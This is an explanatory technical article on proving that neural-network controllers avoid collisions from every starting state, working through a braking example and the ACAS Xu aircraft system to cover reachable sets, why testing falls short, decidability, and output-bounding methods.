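# Proving that a learned controller avoids collision from every starting state

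## What it means to prove that no starting state leads to a collision

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a vehicle or an aircraft and gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish claims about programs and machines. For a learned controller, the most important claim is often that the vehicle will never hit anything, whatever situation it starts from within a stated range. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the range contains infinitely many situations, and a proof has to cover them all in a finite number of steps.

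For this purpose, a neural network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. It passes its inputs through layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then, in the most common design, applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which do not change afterwards, so the same input always gives the same output.

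### Two cars and a braking rule

An example small enough for hand calculation has one car following another along a straight road. Let p be the gap between them in metres and w the closing speed in metres per second, meaning how much faster the rear car travels than the front one, which keeps a constant speed. Once a second a controller in the rear car reads p and w and sets the braking for the next second:

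a = ReLU(w − 0.2p)

That is a neural network with a single node. The rear car brakes only when the closing speed exceeds a fifth of the gap, and it brakes harder the larger the excess. With constant braking over the second, school mechanics gives the new values:

next gap = p − w + a/2  
next speed = w − a

The pair (p, w) is the *state* of this system. Together with the rules, the state determines everything that happens afterwards. It determines the braking, which determines the next state, and so on. The controller and the physics acting on each other in this way form the *closed loop*. The *starting region* is the set of initial states for which safety is claimed, here every combination of p from 20 to 40 and w from 0 to 10. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that count as a collision, here those with p ≤ 0.

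The corner that looks worst is a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. A fifth of the gap is 4, so the controller brakes at 10 − 4 = 6 metres per second squared, and a second later the gap is 13 metres and the closing speed is 4. A fifth of the gap is now 2.6, so the braking drops to 4 − 2.6 = 1.4, and the gap after another second is 9.7. A second after that, it is 7.43. The gap keeps shrinking, more slowly each time, and we cannot tell from these three steps whether it ever reaches zero, or what happens from other starting states such as (21, 10) or (37.2, 4.9).

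The starting region is part of the claim, and enlarging it can make a true claim false. If the gap may start as low as 5 metres, the controller can start from (5, 9). It then brakes at 8, and the next gap is 5 − 9 + 4 = 0, a collision within the first second.

### The claim as a formula

Write I for the starting region, U for the unsafe set and H for the *horizon*, the length of time over which safety is claimed. Nothing in the closed loop is random, so each starting state x has exactly one future. Let s(t, x) be the state that the loop reaches from x after time t. The *reachable set* at time t collects these states over all starts,

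R(t) = { s(t, x) : x in I },

and R[0, H] collects R(t) for every t from 0 to H. The claim of safety is then

R[0, H] ∩ U = ∅,

or in words: no state that the loop can get into within the horizon is a collision. This is how Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, define the problem. One starting state whose trajectory does enter U, a *counterexample*, is enough to refute it.

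When the loop advances in discrete steps, the reachable sets can be defined recursively. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) start with the set of starting states, R₀ = I, and obtain each later set by applying the controller and physics once to every state in the previous set. Safety then means that the reachable set at each step contains none of the states to avoid at that step. The states to avoid can change from step to step, so the definition also covers an obstacle moving along a known path.

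If H is finite, the claim does not cover what happens after H. Extending it to all later times requires another kind of argument, usually an *invariant*, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside.

Calculating the reachable set exactly is rarely possible. Clavière and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable when the physics is non-linear, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, whatever kind of controller is in the loop. Most methods therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. If this larger set doesn't overlap U, neither does the reachable set, which proves the claim. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of states that the loop never enters. In the two-car example, the gaps that can occur after one second run from 13 to 40 metres. The interval from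 10 to 43 is an over-approximation tight enough to rule out a collision in the first second. The interval from −2 to 50 is also a valid over-approximation, but it can't rule out a collision because it overlaps U.

A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Over-approximating methods can be sound, but they are generally incomplete because a loose set can overlap U even when the system is safe. This is why Everett and colleagues put so much effort into computing tight sets.

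The word "complete" in a theorem needs careful reading. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) prove completeness for a method based on *quantisation*, which rounds the state to one of finitely many values before it enters the network. Their procedure makes the rounding finer until it either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original, unrounded system. As they acknowledge, a proof that the rounded system is safe does not establish that the original is safe.

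### ACAS Xu

The second example, ACAS Xu, is one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification. Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tells the aircraft carrying it, the *ownship*, how to turn to keep clear of another aircraft, the *intruder*.

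The designers of ACAS Xu treated avoidance as an optimisation problem under uncertainty, solved it in advance, and stored the answers in a lookup table from sensor readings to turns. According to *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), the original tables would have needed hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning them out reduced that to 2 gigabytes. That is still a lot for certified avionics hardware, so neural networks trained to imitate the table replaced it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as over 2 gigabytes and that of the 45 networks that replace it as under 3 megabytes.

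The controller works from seven inputs:

- the distance from ownship to intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, measured the same way
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

An *advisory* is one of the five commands that the system can issue: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn changes it by 3. Two of the inputs, the previous advisory and the time to vertical conflict, select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five advisories and nine time values (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). The other five inputs go into the selected network, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each and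 gives every advisory a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It repeats this process every second, possibly with a different network.

The last advisory is part of the state because it determines which network is used. Two encounters with identical positions, headings and speeds can develop differently if the ownship was already turning left in only one of them.

For this system, a collision means that the intruder comes within 500 feet of the ownship horizontally when no vertical separation remains. The aviation term is a near mid-air collision, and the two aircraft need not touch. For aircraft at the same altitude, the time to vertical conflict is always zero, so only five of the 45 networks are used and the unsafe set is a circle with a 500-foot radius around the ownship.

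### Why a property of one network evaluation is not enough

Much of the published work on these networks proves properties of a single evaluation, of the form "for all inputs in this range, the output satisfies that condition", rather than R[0, H] ∩ U = ∅. The best-known list is the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked with their solver, Reluplex, which is sound and complete for questions of this type as long as its arithmetic is exact. Specialists call such properties *open-loop*. They are still the standard problems in the field's annual competition, where each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In the 2026 edition, the ACAS Xu benchmark was still these ten properties, spread over 186 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*,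 2026). Until that year's revision, the competition's specification format could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network, which every closed-loop claim needs at a minimum.

The third property on the list does not guarantee safety, although it sounds as if it does. It states that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not output "clear of conflict", so it commands a turn of some kind. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it. It covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more. The edge of the collision circle is at most about 1,300 feet away, so the intruder reaches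 it in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time the strongest available turn swings the ownship's nose by about two degrees and shifts its path sideways by roughly a dozen feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every state the property covers therefore ends in a collision, even though the property holds.

Even when the aircraft start farther apart, a turn advisory at every evaluation does not guarantee that they avoid a collision. With an intruder dead ahead, a network could alternate each second between strong left and strong right. Every evaluation would then produce a turn advisory, yet the heading would return to its original value every two seconds. Suppose the aircraft approach head-on from 8,000 feet apart, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. By the time they pass, the alternating turns have moved the ownship only about 110 feet off its line, well inside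 the 500-foot circle. A strong turn held in one direction would have moved it about 700 feet. The difference comes from the sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response, and a single evaluation includes neither.

The two-car example shows the same thing with less geometry. The braking rule has an obvious open-loop property, which is that the car brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds a fifth of the gap. A controller with a tenth of the strength, a = 0.1 × ReLU(w − 0.2p), still has this property for every input. But from (20, 10) the gaps after each second are now 10.3, 1.27 and −6.98, so the cars collide in the third second.

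A violated property is not necessarily evidence of a collision either. Another property on the list requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. After a turn, they may keep advising a turn even though the intruder is far away.

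Open-loop results are still useful. They can expose errors in training, and many closed-loop proofs rely on bounding the output of one evaluation. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### The choices that fix the claim

The claim "ACAS Xu is safe" can be proved or refuted only once someone has defined the starting region, the physics and the behaviour of the other aircraft. Two closed-loop studies of the same networks defined these very differently.

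| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the start | 8,000 ft | more than 60,760 ft |
| Ownship speed | 700 ft/s | any from 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 600 ft/s | any from 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Altitude | equal | equal, or vertical separation running out |
| Intruder's path | straight | straight |
| Advisory takes effect | one control period after the reading | at once |
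| Collision check | at every instant | once a second |
| Horizon | 20 s | no fixed limit |

Both start the encounter at the edge of some range, where the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder or where the networks begin to operate. A claim about every state in the space would be trivially false, because the space includes aircraft 600 feet apart and flying straight at each other. It would also cover many states that no real encounter passes through. Starting at the edge avoids both problems and loses little, because an intruder at the same altitude cannot get close without first crossing it. However, if the sensors miss an intruder until it is 3,000 feet away, a proof that begins at 8,000 feet with a working controller does not apply.

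Clavière and colleagues let the intruder start anywhere on the 8,000-foot circle, with any heading that points into it. Taken literally, this leaves out cases where the ownship overtakes the intruder. A slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way as the ownship, has a heading that points out of the circle, yet the distance between the two aircraft shrinks by 100 feet every second. They also assume that the last advisory was "clear of conflict", so their claim does not cover an ownship already turning when the intruder appears.

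The time horizon has to suit the starting distance. From 60,760 feet, two aircraft flying head-on at top speed need about 25 seconds to reach the collision circle, so a claim covering only 20 seconds would hold for any controller, even one that never turns. An ownship flying at 100 feet per second needs about ten minutes to reach a stationary intruder from the same distance. From 8,000 feet, at the speeds in the table, a head-on encounter takes less than six seconds, so 20 seconds is a reasonable limit. Clavière and colleagues' procedure reports success only if the intruder has also left the circle again within the 20 seconds, so an encounter still in progress at the end does not count as safe.

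Symmetry makes the region smaller without loss of generality. Eight numbers describe two aircraft in a plane, with two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. The advisories depend only on relative position and relative heading, so one can put either aircraft at the origin and point it in a convenient direction, which leaves five numbers. Bak and Tran fix the intruder, which is at the origin flying due east at the moment of collision. Sheikhi and Bak fix the ownship. The two-car example does the same by keeping only the gap and the closing speed. An encounter from the left is also the mirror image of one from the right, but training does not force a network to treat them as mirror images, so a proof for one side does not carry over to the other.

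Each speed may be a single value or a range, and each range makes the proof much harder because it adds a dimension to the starting region. Sheikhi and Bak built eight benchmark problems of increasing difficulty this way. The first varies only the starting distance, over a band of 2,400 feet. The last varies the distance, both speeds and the intruder's heading, and in 2023 they thought existing tools could not fully verify it. Even in that problem, each aircraft keeps its starting speed. Verification is harder still if speeds can change in flight, by up to 5 feet per second every second in one variant they suggest.

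The behaviour of the other vehicle probably matters more than any of these. If the intruder may manoeuvre, each starting state has many possible futures, and the reachable set must contain them all. The formula stays the same, but the claim becomes much stronger, and sometimes too strong for any controller to satisfy. As Sheikhi and Bak remark, an intruder that is faster than the ownship and turns towards it at every step makes the system unsafe. A sensible claim therefore has to limit what the intruder may do. For the two cars, suppose that the front car may brake at 3 metres per second squared. From (20, 10) the gaps become 11.5, 5.35, 0.67 and −2.94, so the cars now collide in the fourth second, even though the controller and the starting region are unchanged.

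A proof can account for imperfect sensors and actuators in the same way. Everett and colleagues add noise to the measurements and the motion and assume only that it stays within known bounds, so their reachable sets cover every sequence of disturbances within those bounds. For ACAS Xu, Sheikhi and Bak suggest position errors of 100 feet, weak turns between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, and delays of up to a quarter second before an advisory takes effect. They also offer a simulated F-16, with 16 state variables per aircraft, to replace the usual idealised point that turns at exactly the commanded rate.

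Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with the controller's commands and an intruder that flies straight. They justify these assumptions by arguing that a system should be safe at least under ideal conditions. This argument supports refutations better than proofs, because a collision under ideal conditions is still a collision in any richer model that includes those conditions, while a proof may no longer hold once the model allows other conditions.

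The proof also depends on how the model handles time. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the controller may take up to a full period to compute, so the advisory based on one second's reading steers the aircraft during the next. At a closing speed of 1,300 feet per second, the aircraft get 1,300 feet closer during a one-second delay. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) instead lets the controller act continuously and describes this as the most accurate model possible. The periodic model is more accurate for a controller that runs once a second.

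How often a proof checks for collisions is a separate choice from how often the controller acts. Bak and Tran check once a second, for simplicity, and note that standard techniques could extend their analysis to continuous time. At the highest speeds they allow, an intruder flying head-on through the middle of the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle is inside it for about 0.42 seconds, so a direct hit can happen entirely between two checks. Clavière and colleagues bound the states over the whole of each interval, and they criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu by Julian and Kochenderfer for examining only separate instants. For the two cars, checking only at the end of each second misses no collisions under the original rule. The rear car never brakes so hard that the closing speed turns negative, so the gap cannot grow during a second and is smallest at the end.

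## Why testing or enumerating starting states cannot settle the question

With the starting region, the physics and the other vehicle's behaviour fixed, a computer can simulate the closed loop from any one starting state. One collision disproves the claim that the controller avoids collision from every starting state, but a run without a collision shows only that it does so from one of infinitely many states. More collision-free runs cannot prove the claim without an argument that also covers the states between those tested.

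### Running a grid of starting states

Five quantities describe the start of an ACAS Xu encounter at equal altitude: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's direction, its heading and the two speeds. Taking 100 evenly spaced values of each gives 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ combinations. At a millisecond per run, one processor would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to run them all. A server with 128 processors would take less than a day, so a grid this size is feasible to run.

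Testing a grid of starting states leaves the states between grid points untested. On a circle of 60,760 feet around the ownship, points in 100 evenly spaced directions are about 3,800 feet apart, while the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across. With 100 values between 0 and 1,200 feet per second, neighbouring intruder speeds differ by 12 feet per second, which changes the intruder's position by more than 700 feet after a minute. A grid ten times finer on every axis would still leave gaps, and it would need 100,000 times as many runs, taking about 32,000 years on one processor.

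A grid can nevertheless amount to a proof if we know how far apart nearby trajectories can drift. Take the difference between two states to be the largest difference in any one coordinate, and suppose there is a number Λ such that, for all starting states x and y and all times t up to the horizon,

|s(t, x) − s(t, y)| ≤ Λ · |x − y|.

If the grid has spacing h on every axis, each starting state lies within h/2 of a tested one, so its trajectory stays within Λh/2 of a tested trajectory. If every tested trajectory stays more than Λh/2 away from the unsafe set, no untested trajectory can enter that set.

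For the two cars, two runs differ most after three seconds if the rear car never brakes. The closing speed w then stays constant and the gap shrinks by 3w, so if two starts differ by 1 metre in gap and 1 metre per second in closing speed, their final gaps can differ by 4 metres. Braking reduces this difference, so Λ = 4. A grid with a spacing of 2.5 has nine gaps and five speeds, which gives 45 runs, and each run must keep a gap of more than 4 × 1.25 = 5 metres. The smallest gap in any of them is 7.43 metres, in the run that starts at (20, 10), which proves that no state in the starting region leads to a collision within three seconds.

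Longer horizons require a finer grid because Λ usually grows with time. Suppose the separation between two aircraft encounters grows as e^(0.1t) and every tested run clears the collision circle by 100 feet. The grid spacing must then be below 200/Λ feet. Over 20 seconds, Λ is e², about 7.4, so a spacing of 27 feet is enough. Over 60 seconds, Λ is e⁶, about 403, so the spacing must be about half a foot. The finer grid needs about 55 times as many values on each axis, so with five axes it needs almost 500 million times as many runs. With an unlimited horizon, the required spacing can shrink to zero, in which case no finite grid is fine enough.

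Someone also has to derive the factor Λ from the equations, because test runs can show that trajectories separate by at least a certain factor, but never that they separate by at most that factor. The easy way is to bound the separation over one step and multiply over all the steps. In the two-car example, a difference at most doubles each second, so multiplying gives 2³ = 8 after three seconds instead of the true 4, and 1,024 after ten seconds instead of the true 11. The smallest gap after ten seconds is 1.19 metres, so proving the ten-second claim takes about 5,000 runs with the true factor and about 37 million with the multiplied one.

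ACAS Xu may have no finite Λ. The braking rule responds to a slightly different state with slightly different braking, but ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories, so two states on opposite sides of a switching boundary get different advisories however close together they are. If the ownship turns strongly left for a second from one state and strongly right from the other, then flies straight, the two headings differ by 6 degrees. At 700 feet per second, the two paths are more than 700 feet apart ten seconds later, even if they started a millionth of a foot apart.

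Even the way the system measures angles creates such a boundary. The intruder's direction runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so this input jumps from one end of its range to the other when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship. In one 159-second encounter that Bak and Tran traced, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right at exactly this moment, about 17 seconds before the collision. They think the jump probably caused the change.

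The separation argument works again for a group of starting states that all receive the same advisories at the same times. But testing a few members does not show that the others receive the same advisories. Proving that they do requires bounding the network's output over the whole group.

### What random runs establish

Testers often draw starting states at random instead of from a grid. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn start leads to a collision. The chance that n independent runs all avoid collision is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn), which drops to 5% when qn is about 3. So after n runs without a collision, we can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n. After 1.5 million such runs, this bound is about two in a million.

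This bound requires no knowledge of the network or the physics and does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is an advantage over the grid. But a small share of a five-dimensional region can still cover a wide range on every axis. A box that spans 7% of the range on each axis takes up 0.07⁵ of the region, or 1.7 in a million. For ACAS Xu, such a box would cover about 25 degrees of direction and about 80 feet per second of each aircraft's speed. At 95% confidence, 1.5 million runs without a collision would not rule out that every encounter in the box ends in one.

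Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aeronautics requirement for catastrophic failures, a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A simulator that finishes an encounter in a millisecond can run three billion encounters in 35 days, but the result then depends on how it draws them. If it rarely produces a fast ownship meeting a slow intruder, the bound allows a high failure rate for those encounters, however many runs there are in total.

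Bak and Tran tried random testing on ACAS Xu after they had already found that it was unsafe by searching backwards from collisions. They drew the starting distance from a band just outside the system's range, and drew the angles and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with the vertical separation running out. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the number used in an earlier risk assessment of the networks.

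At equal altitude, a batch of 1.5 million runs contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. When vertical separation was running out, the average was 0.07 per batch, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of those 100 batches contained none. A tester with one of the clean batches would have correctly concluded that the failing share was below two in a million, even though the system was unsafe.

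The collisions that the random runs did find also gave a misleading picture of where the danger lies. At equal altitude, they typically involved a fast intruder and a slow ownship, with mean speeds of 997.8 and 133.4 feet per second. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.) The backward search found collisions far outside that pattern:

| Most extreme speed in any collision found | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
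|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, equal altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, equal altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, vertical separation running out | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

The 927.6 figure may be wrong, because the paper also reports a standard deviation of 147.5 for the intruder's speed, which is too large for values between 927.6 and 1,200 with that mean. The two ownship rows don't have this problem and support the same conclusion. An engineer who relied on the random runs might have approved the system for every ownship faster than 500 feet per second, but it would have been unsafe at those speeds too.

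Aviation studies usually compare the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions of its own. In one of their cases, the system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path after the ownship had cleared it.

### Choosing the runs more cleverly

Uniform sampling places most runs where the outcome is not in doubt. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run, usually near the boundary between success and failure. Finding what such a search misses requires a case where the full answer is known. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) provides one in its tests of a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards.

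They first ran a complete grid of 1,152 simulated trials over six parameters, including the weather and the reverse speed at which the spin begins. A trial succeeded if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 trials (16.9%) succeeded. They then replayed an adaptive search on the recorded outcomes. It started with the extreme values of the parameters, narrowed down the boundary wherever two outcomes differed, probed the middle of the grid, and then tested every neighbour of each successful trial.

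The search stopped after 631 trials, having found 181 of the 195 successes. The 14 it missed were in two small isolated regions, where 12 of 96 trials and 2 of 96 trials succeeded. The search had run 36 trials in one region and 32 in the other, and all of them failed.

The missed trials were successes, so the error was on the cautious side. With a collision avoidance system the proportions are reversed and nearly every start is safe, so testing every neighbour of each safe run would mean running almost the entire grid. A search that followed failures instead would need fewer runs, but it could miss an isolated pocket of failures, just as this search missed isolated pockets of success.

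The study also shows how much a success rate depends on test conditions. The same controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% in the conditions its developers used for training. Part of the drop comes from grid points that moved the controller's switching thresholds away from their trained values, so the 16.9% figure does not measure the controller as designed. The starting state also mattered a great deal. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, no trial succeeded in any weather, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.

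### Reachable sets calibrated on test runs

Sampling can also produce sets of states that the system is likely to stay inside, rather than a failure rate. Conformal prediction starts from a rough guess at where the system will go, scores each calibration run by how far it strays from that guess, and widens the guess into sets that contain all the runs, or all but a few of the highest-scoring ones. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that guarantees, with 95% confidence in the calibration, that a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the sets at every step. This takes at least 59 calibration runs, however long the horizon, which agrees with the earlier rule because 3/59 is about 5%. If the sets avoid all collisions, the probability of a collision is at most 5%, with the same confidence.

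For some systems, a probability is the most that anyone can prove. If the noise follows a bell curve, arbitrarily large disturbances are possible and the reachable set is the entire space. But the guarantee applies to new runs drawn in the same way as the calibration runs, and Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the new runs are drawn differently. Their system has five state variables, and the calibration runs started at random points in a box and used random control inputs. They compared three ways of calibrating the sets. Two score the states directly, one using a fitted model of the physics and one without it. The third, their own, scores only the difference between the actual state and the model's prediction. The table gives the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets.

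| Test runs | States, with model | States, no model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the calibration runs | 98.2 | 97.7 | 100.00 |
| Starting at the corners of the box | 62.1 | 73.8 | 99.98 |
| Different controller | 97.0 | 83.0 | 100.00 |
| Corners and different controller | 66.7 | 11.3 | 100.00 |

The corners belong to the same starting box, so the runs from them stayed within the region. A claim about every starting state has to hold at the corners too, but sets that contained about 98% of the random runs contained only 62% or 74% of the corner runs.

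The third method can handle a change in starting states because it doesn't rely on sampling them. It pushes the whole starting box through the fitted model and uses the calibration runs only to measure the noise and the model's inaccuracy, which hardly depend on where a run starts. However, its final sets have about six times the volume, and the noise has to stay the same. A formal guarantee for new starting states or a new controller also requires a bound on the model's error, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

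### What an algorithm can decide

Sampling can't settle the question, but there are algorithms that always return the right answer for a single evaluation of a ReLU network, as opposed to a whole closed loop. Given a network with rational weights and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, they decide whether any input satisfies all the constraints. To check a safety property, one describes the bad outputs and asks whether any allowed input produces them.

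This problem is NP-complete. A "yes" answer can be confirmed quickly with a short certificate, but no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Katz and colleagues stated this result in their paper on Reluplex, but their proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. One gap was that the original proof used an input as the certificate without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead records, for each ReLU node, whether it outputs zero or passes its input through. With those choices fixed, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming quickly finds a suitable input or shows that there is none.

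Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, each either active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verification is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, though it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit. A particular network may still be manageable because a solver can often rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once, and Katz and colleagues settled many properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Modelling the limited precision of a real computer doesn't make the worst case easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports, in a survey of earlier results, that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that work with rounded numbers and properties stated in terms of bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

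A closed loop that runs for a fixed number of steps is still decidable if the starting and unsafe sets have flat sides and the physics is linear or piecewise linear. Both the physics and a ReLU network then turn a flat-sided set into finitely many flat-sided sets, so one can compute the reachable set exactly, step by step. Over three seconds, the two-car loop is in effect one network with three ReLU nodes. Each node is either on or off, so at most eight linear programs decide the claim. For 60 seconds there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸. Only 61 of them are possible in this example, because once the rear car starts to brake, it keeps braking as long as there is a gap. Other controllers may not rule out so many combinations. Bak and Tran note that exact computation of this kind takes a lot of computing time when the starting region is large.

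With an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 result for sufficiently general *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, as an aircraft under changing advisories does. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that the problem remains undecidable even with practically no physics, when the next state is just the controller's output. The controller in that proof is a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

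Schilling and Zimmermann's proof makes the closed loop run a computer program. The three numbers in the state are the program's current line and the values of its two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The network they build carries out one line per evaluation. They define the unsafe states as those in which the program has reached its last line. An algorithm that could always tell whether the loop reaches an unsafe state could also tell whether any such program ever stops, a problem long known to have no algorithmic solution.

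The problem is undecidable even with only one starting state, as in the construction, because the horizon is unlimited and the counters can grow without limit.

If a system's physics is piecewise linear, as in some models of adaptive cruise control, an algorithm can compute the set of states reachable after one step, after two, and so on, and check each set for collisions. It will eventually find a collision if one is possible but may run forever if none is, so it can prove that a controller is unsafe but not always that it is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a somewhat wider class of physics, which they define using automata that read numbers digit by digit.

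Undecidability rules out a method that is both sound and complete for every closed loop, but not a proof that a particular loop is safe.

ACAS Xu is not one of the systems whose reachable states can be computed exactly, even for a few seconds. While an advisory stays the same, the motion of the two aircraft is linear in their positions and velocities. But the networks take a distance and two angles as inputs, and calculating these from positions requires a square root and an arctangent, which can turn a flat-sided set of states into a curved one.

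## Bounding where a whole set of starting states can go

Because exact reachable sets are out of reach for ACAS Xu, verification tools over-approximate them, one control period at a time.

### One control step for a set

Clavière and colleagues describe a set of encounters by a box, which gives a range for each state variable, together with the advisory in force. One of their boxes contains every encounter in which the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead, at most 20 feet to one side and flying almost straight at the ownship. For each box and each control period, they make four calculations:

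1. Convert the ranges of positions into ranges for the network's inputs. In this box, the distance to the intruder lies between 8,000 and just over 8,500 feet.
2. Bound the five scores that the network can produce from any inputs in those ranges.
3. List every advisory that could have the lowest score.
4. Bound the motion during the period under the advisory already in force. This gives a large box that contains every state the aircraft pass through during the period, and a smaller one that contains the states at its end.

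The large box must not touch the collision circle. The next period starts from the small box, paired with each advisory from the list. In this model an advisory takes effect one period after the reading, so the network and motion calculations start from the same box. In the two-car example the braking takes effect at once, so the range of possible braking has to be known before the motion can be bounded.

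The result is sound because each calculation may add states but never drops any. If a box contains the true state at the start of a period, one of its successors contains the true state at the end.

### Bounding the network's output

The fastest way to bound a network's outputs is interval propagation, which replaces each input and neuron value with a range. The largest value of a weighted sum comes from the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value. Applying the ReLU to both values gives the neuron's output range. The whole calculation takes about as much work as evaluating the network twice.

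For the two cars, with gaps p from 20 to 40 and closing speeds w from 0 to 10, the node's input w − 0.2p lies between 0 − 8 = −8 and 10 − 4 = 6, so the braking a lies between 0 and 6. The next gap, p − w + a/2, is therefore at least 20 − 10 + 0 = 10, although the true minimum is 13. The next closing speed, w − a, lies between −6 and 10, so after another second the gap is at least 10 − 10 + 0 = 0. These interval bounds do not rule out a collision after two seconds, even though the true minimum gap is 9.7.

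The bound of 10 combines a gap of 20, a closing speed of 10 and no braking. No car behaves like this, because the controller brakes at 6 in that state. Everett and colleagues criticise some earlier closed-loop methods for the same reason, because those methods apply the controller's most extreme outputs at every state, including states where it would never choose them.

Linear bounds keep track of how the output depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU node's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Over that range, the graph of ReLU(z) lies below the straight line joining its two ends,

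ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and above any line kz with a slope k between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign, no approximation is necessary, because the node either passes its input through or outputs zero.

With k = 1, the lower line is ReLU(z) ≥ z, so the braking is at least w − 0.2p. Substituting this into the formula for the next gap gives

next gap ≥ p − w + (w − 0.2p)/2 = 0.9p − 0.5w.

Over the whole starting region, this is at least 0.9 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 13, which is the true minimum. The upper line gives a maximum gap of 40, which is also exact, whereas intervals gave 43.

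For a slope of k, the smallest gap comes out as 10 + 3k, so k = 0 is no better than intervals. The CROWN method sets the slopes by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts them to tighten the final bound.

In a network with several layers, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's nodes, then replaces each node with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear expression in the network's inputs, whose smallest value over a box is always at a corner. Everett and colleagues extend the substitution to the physics. For each limit on the next state, they choose the line that gives the worst case, just as the two-car calculation used the weakest possible braking to find the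 smallest gap.

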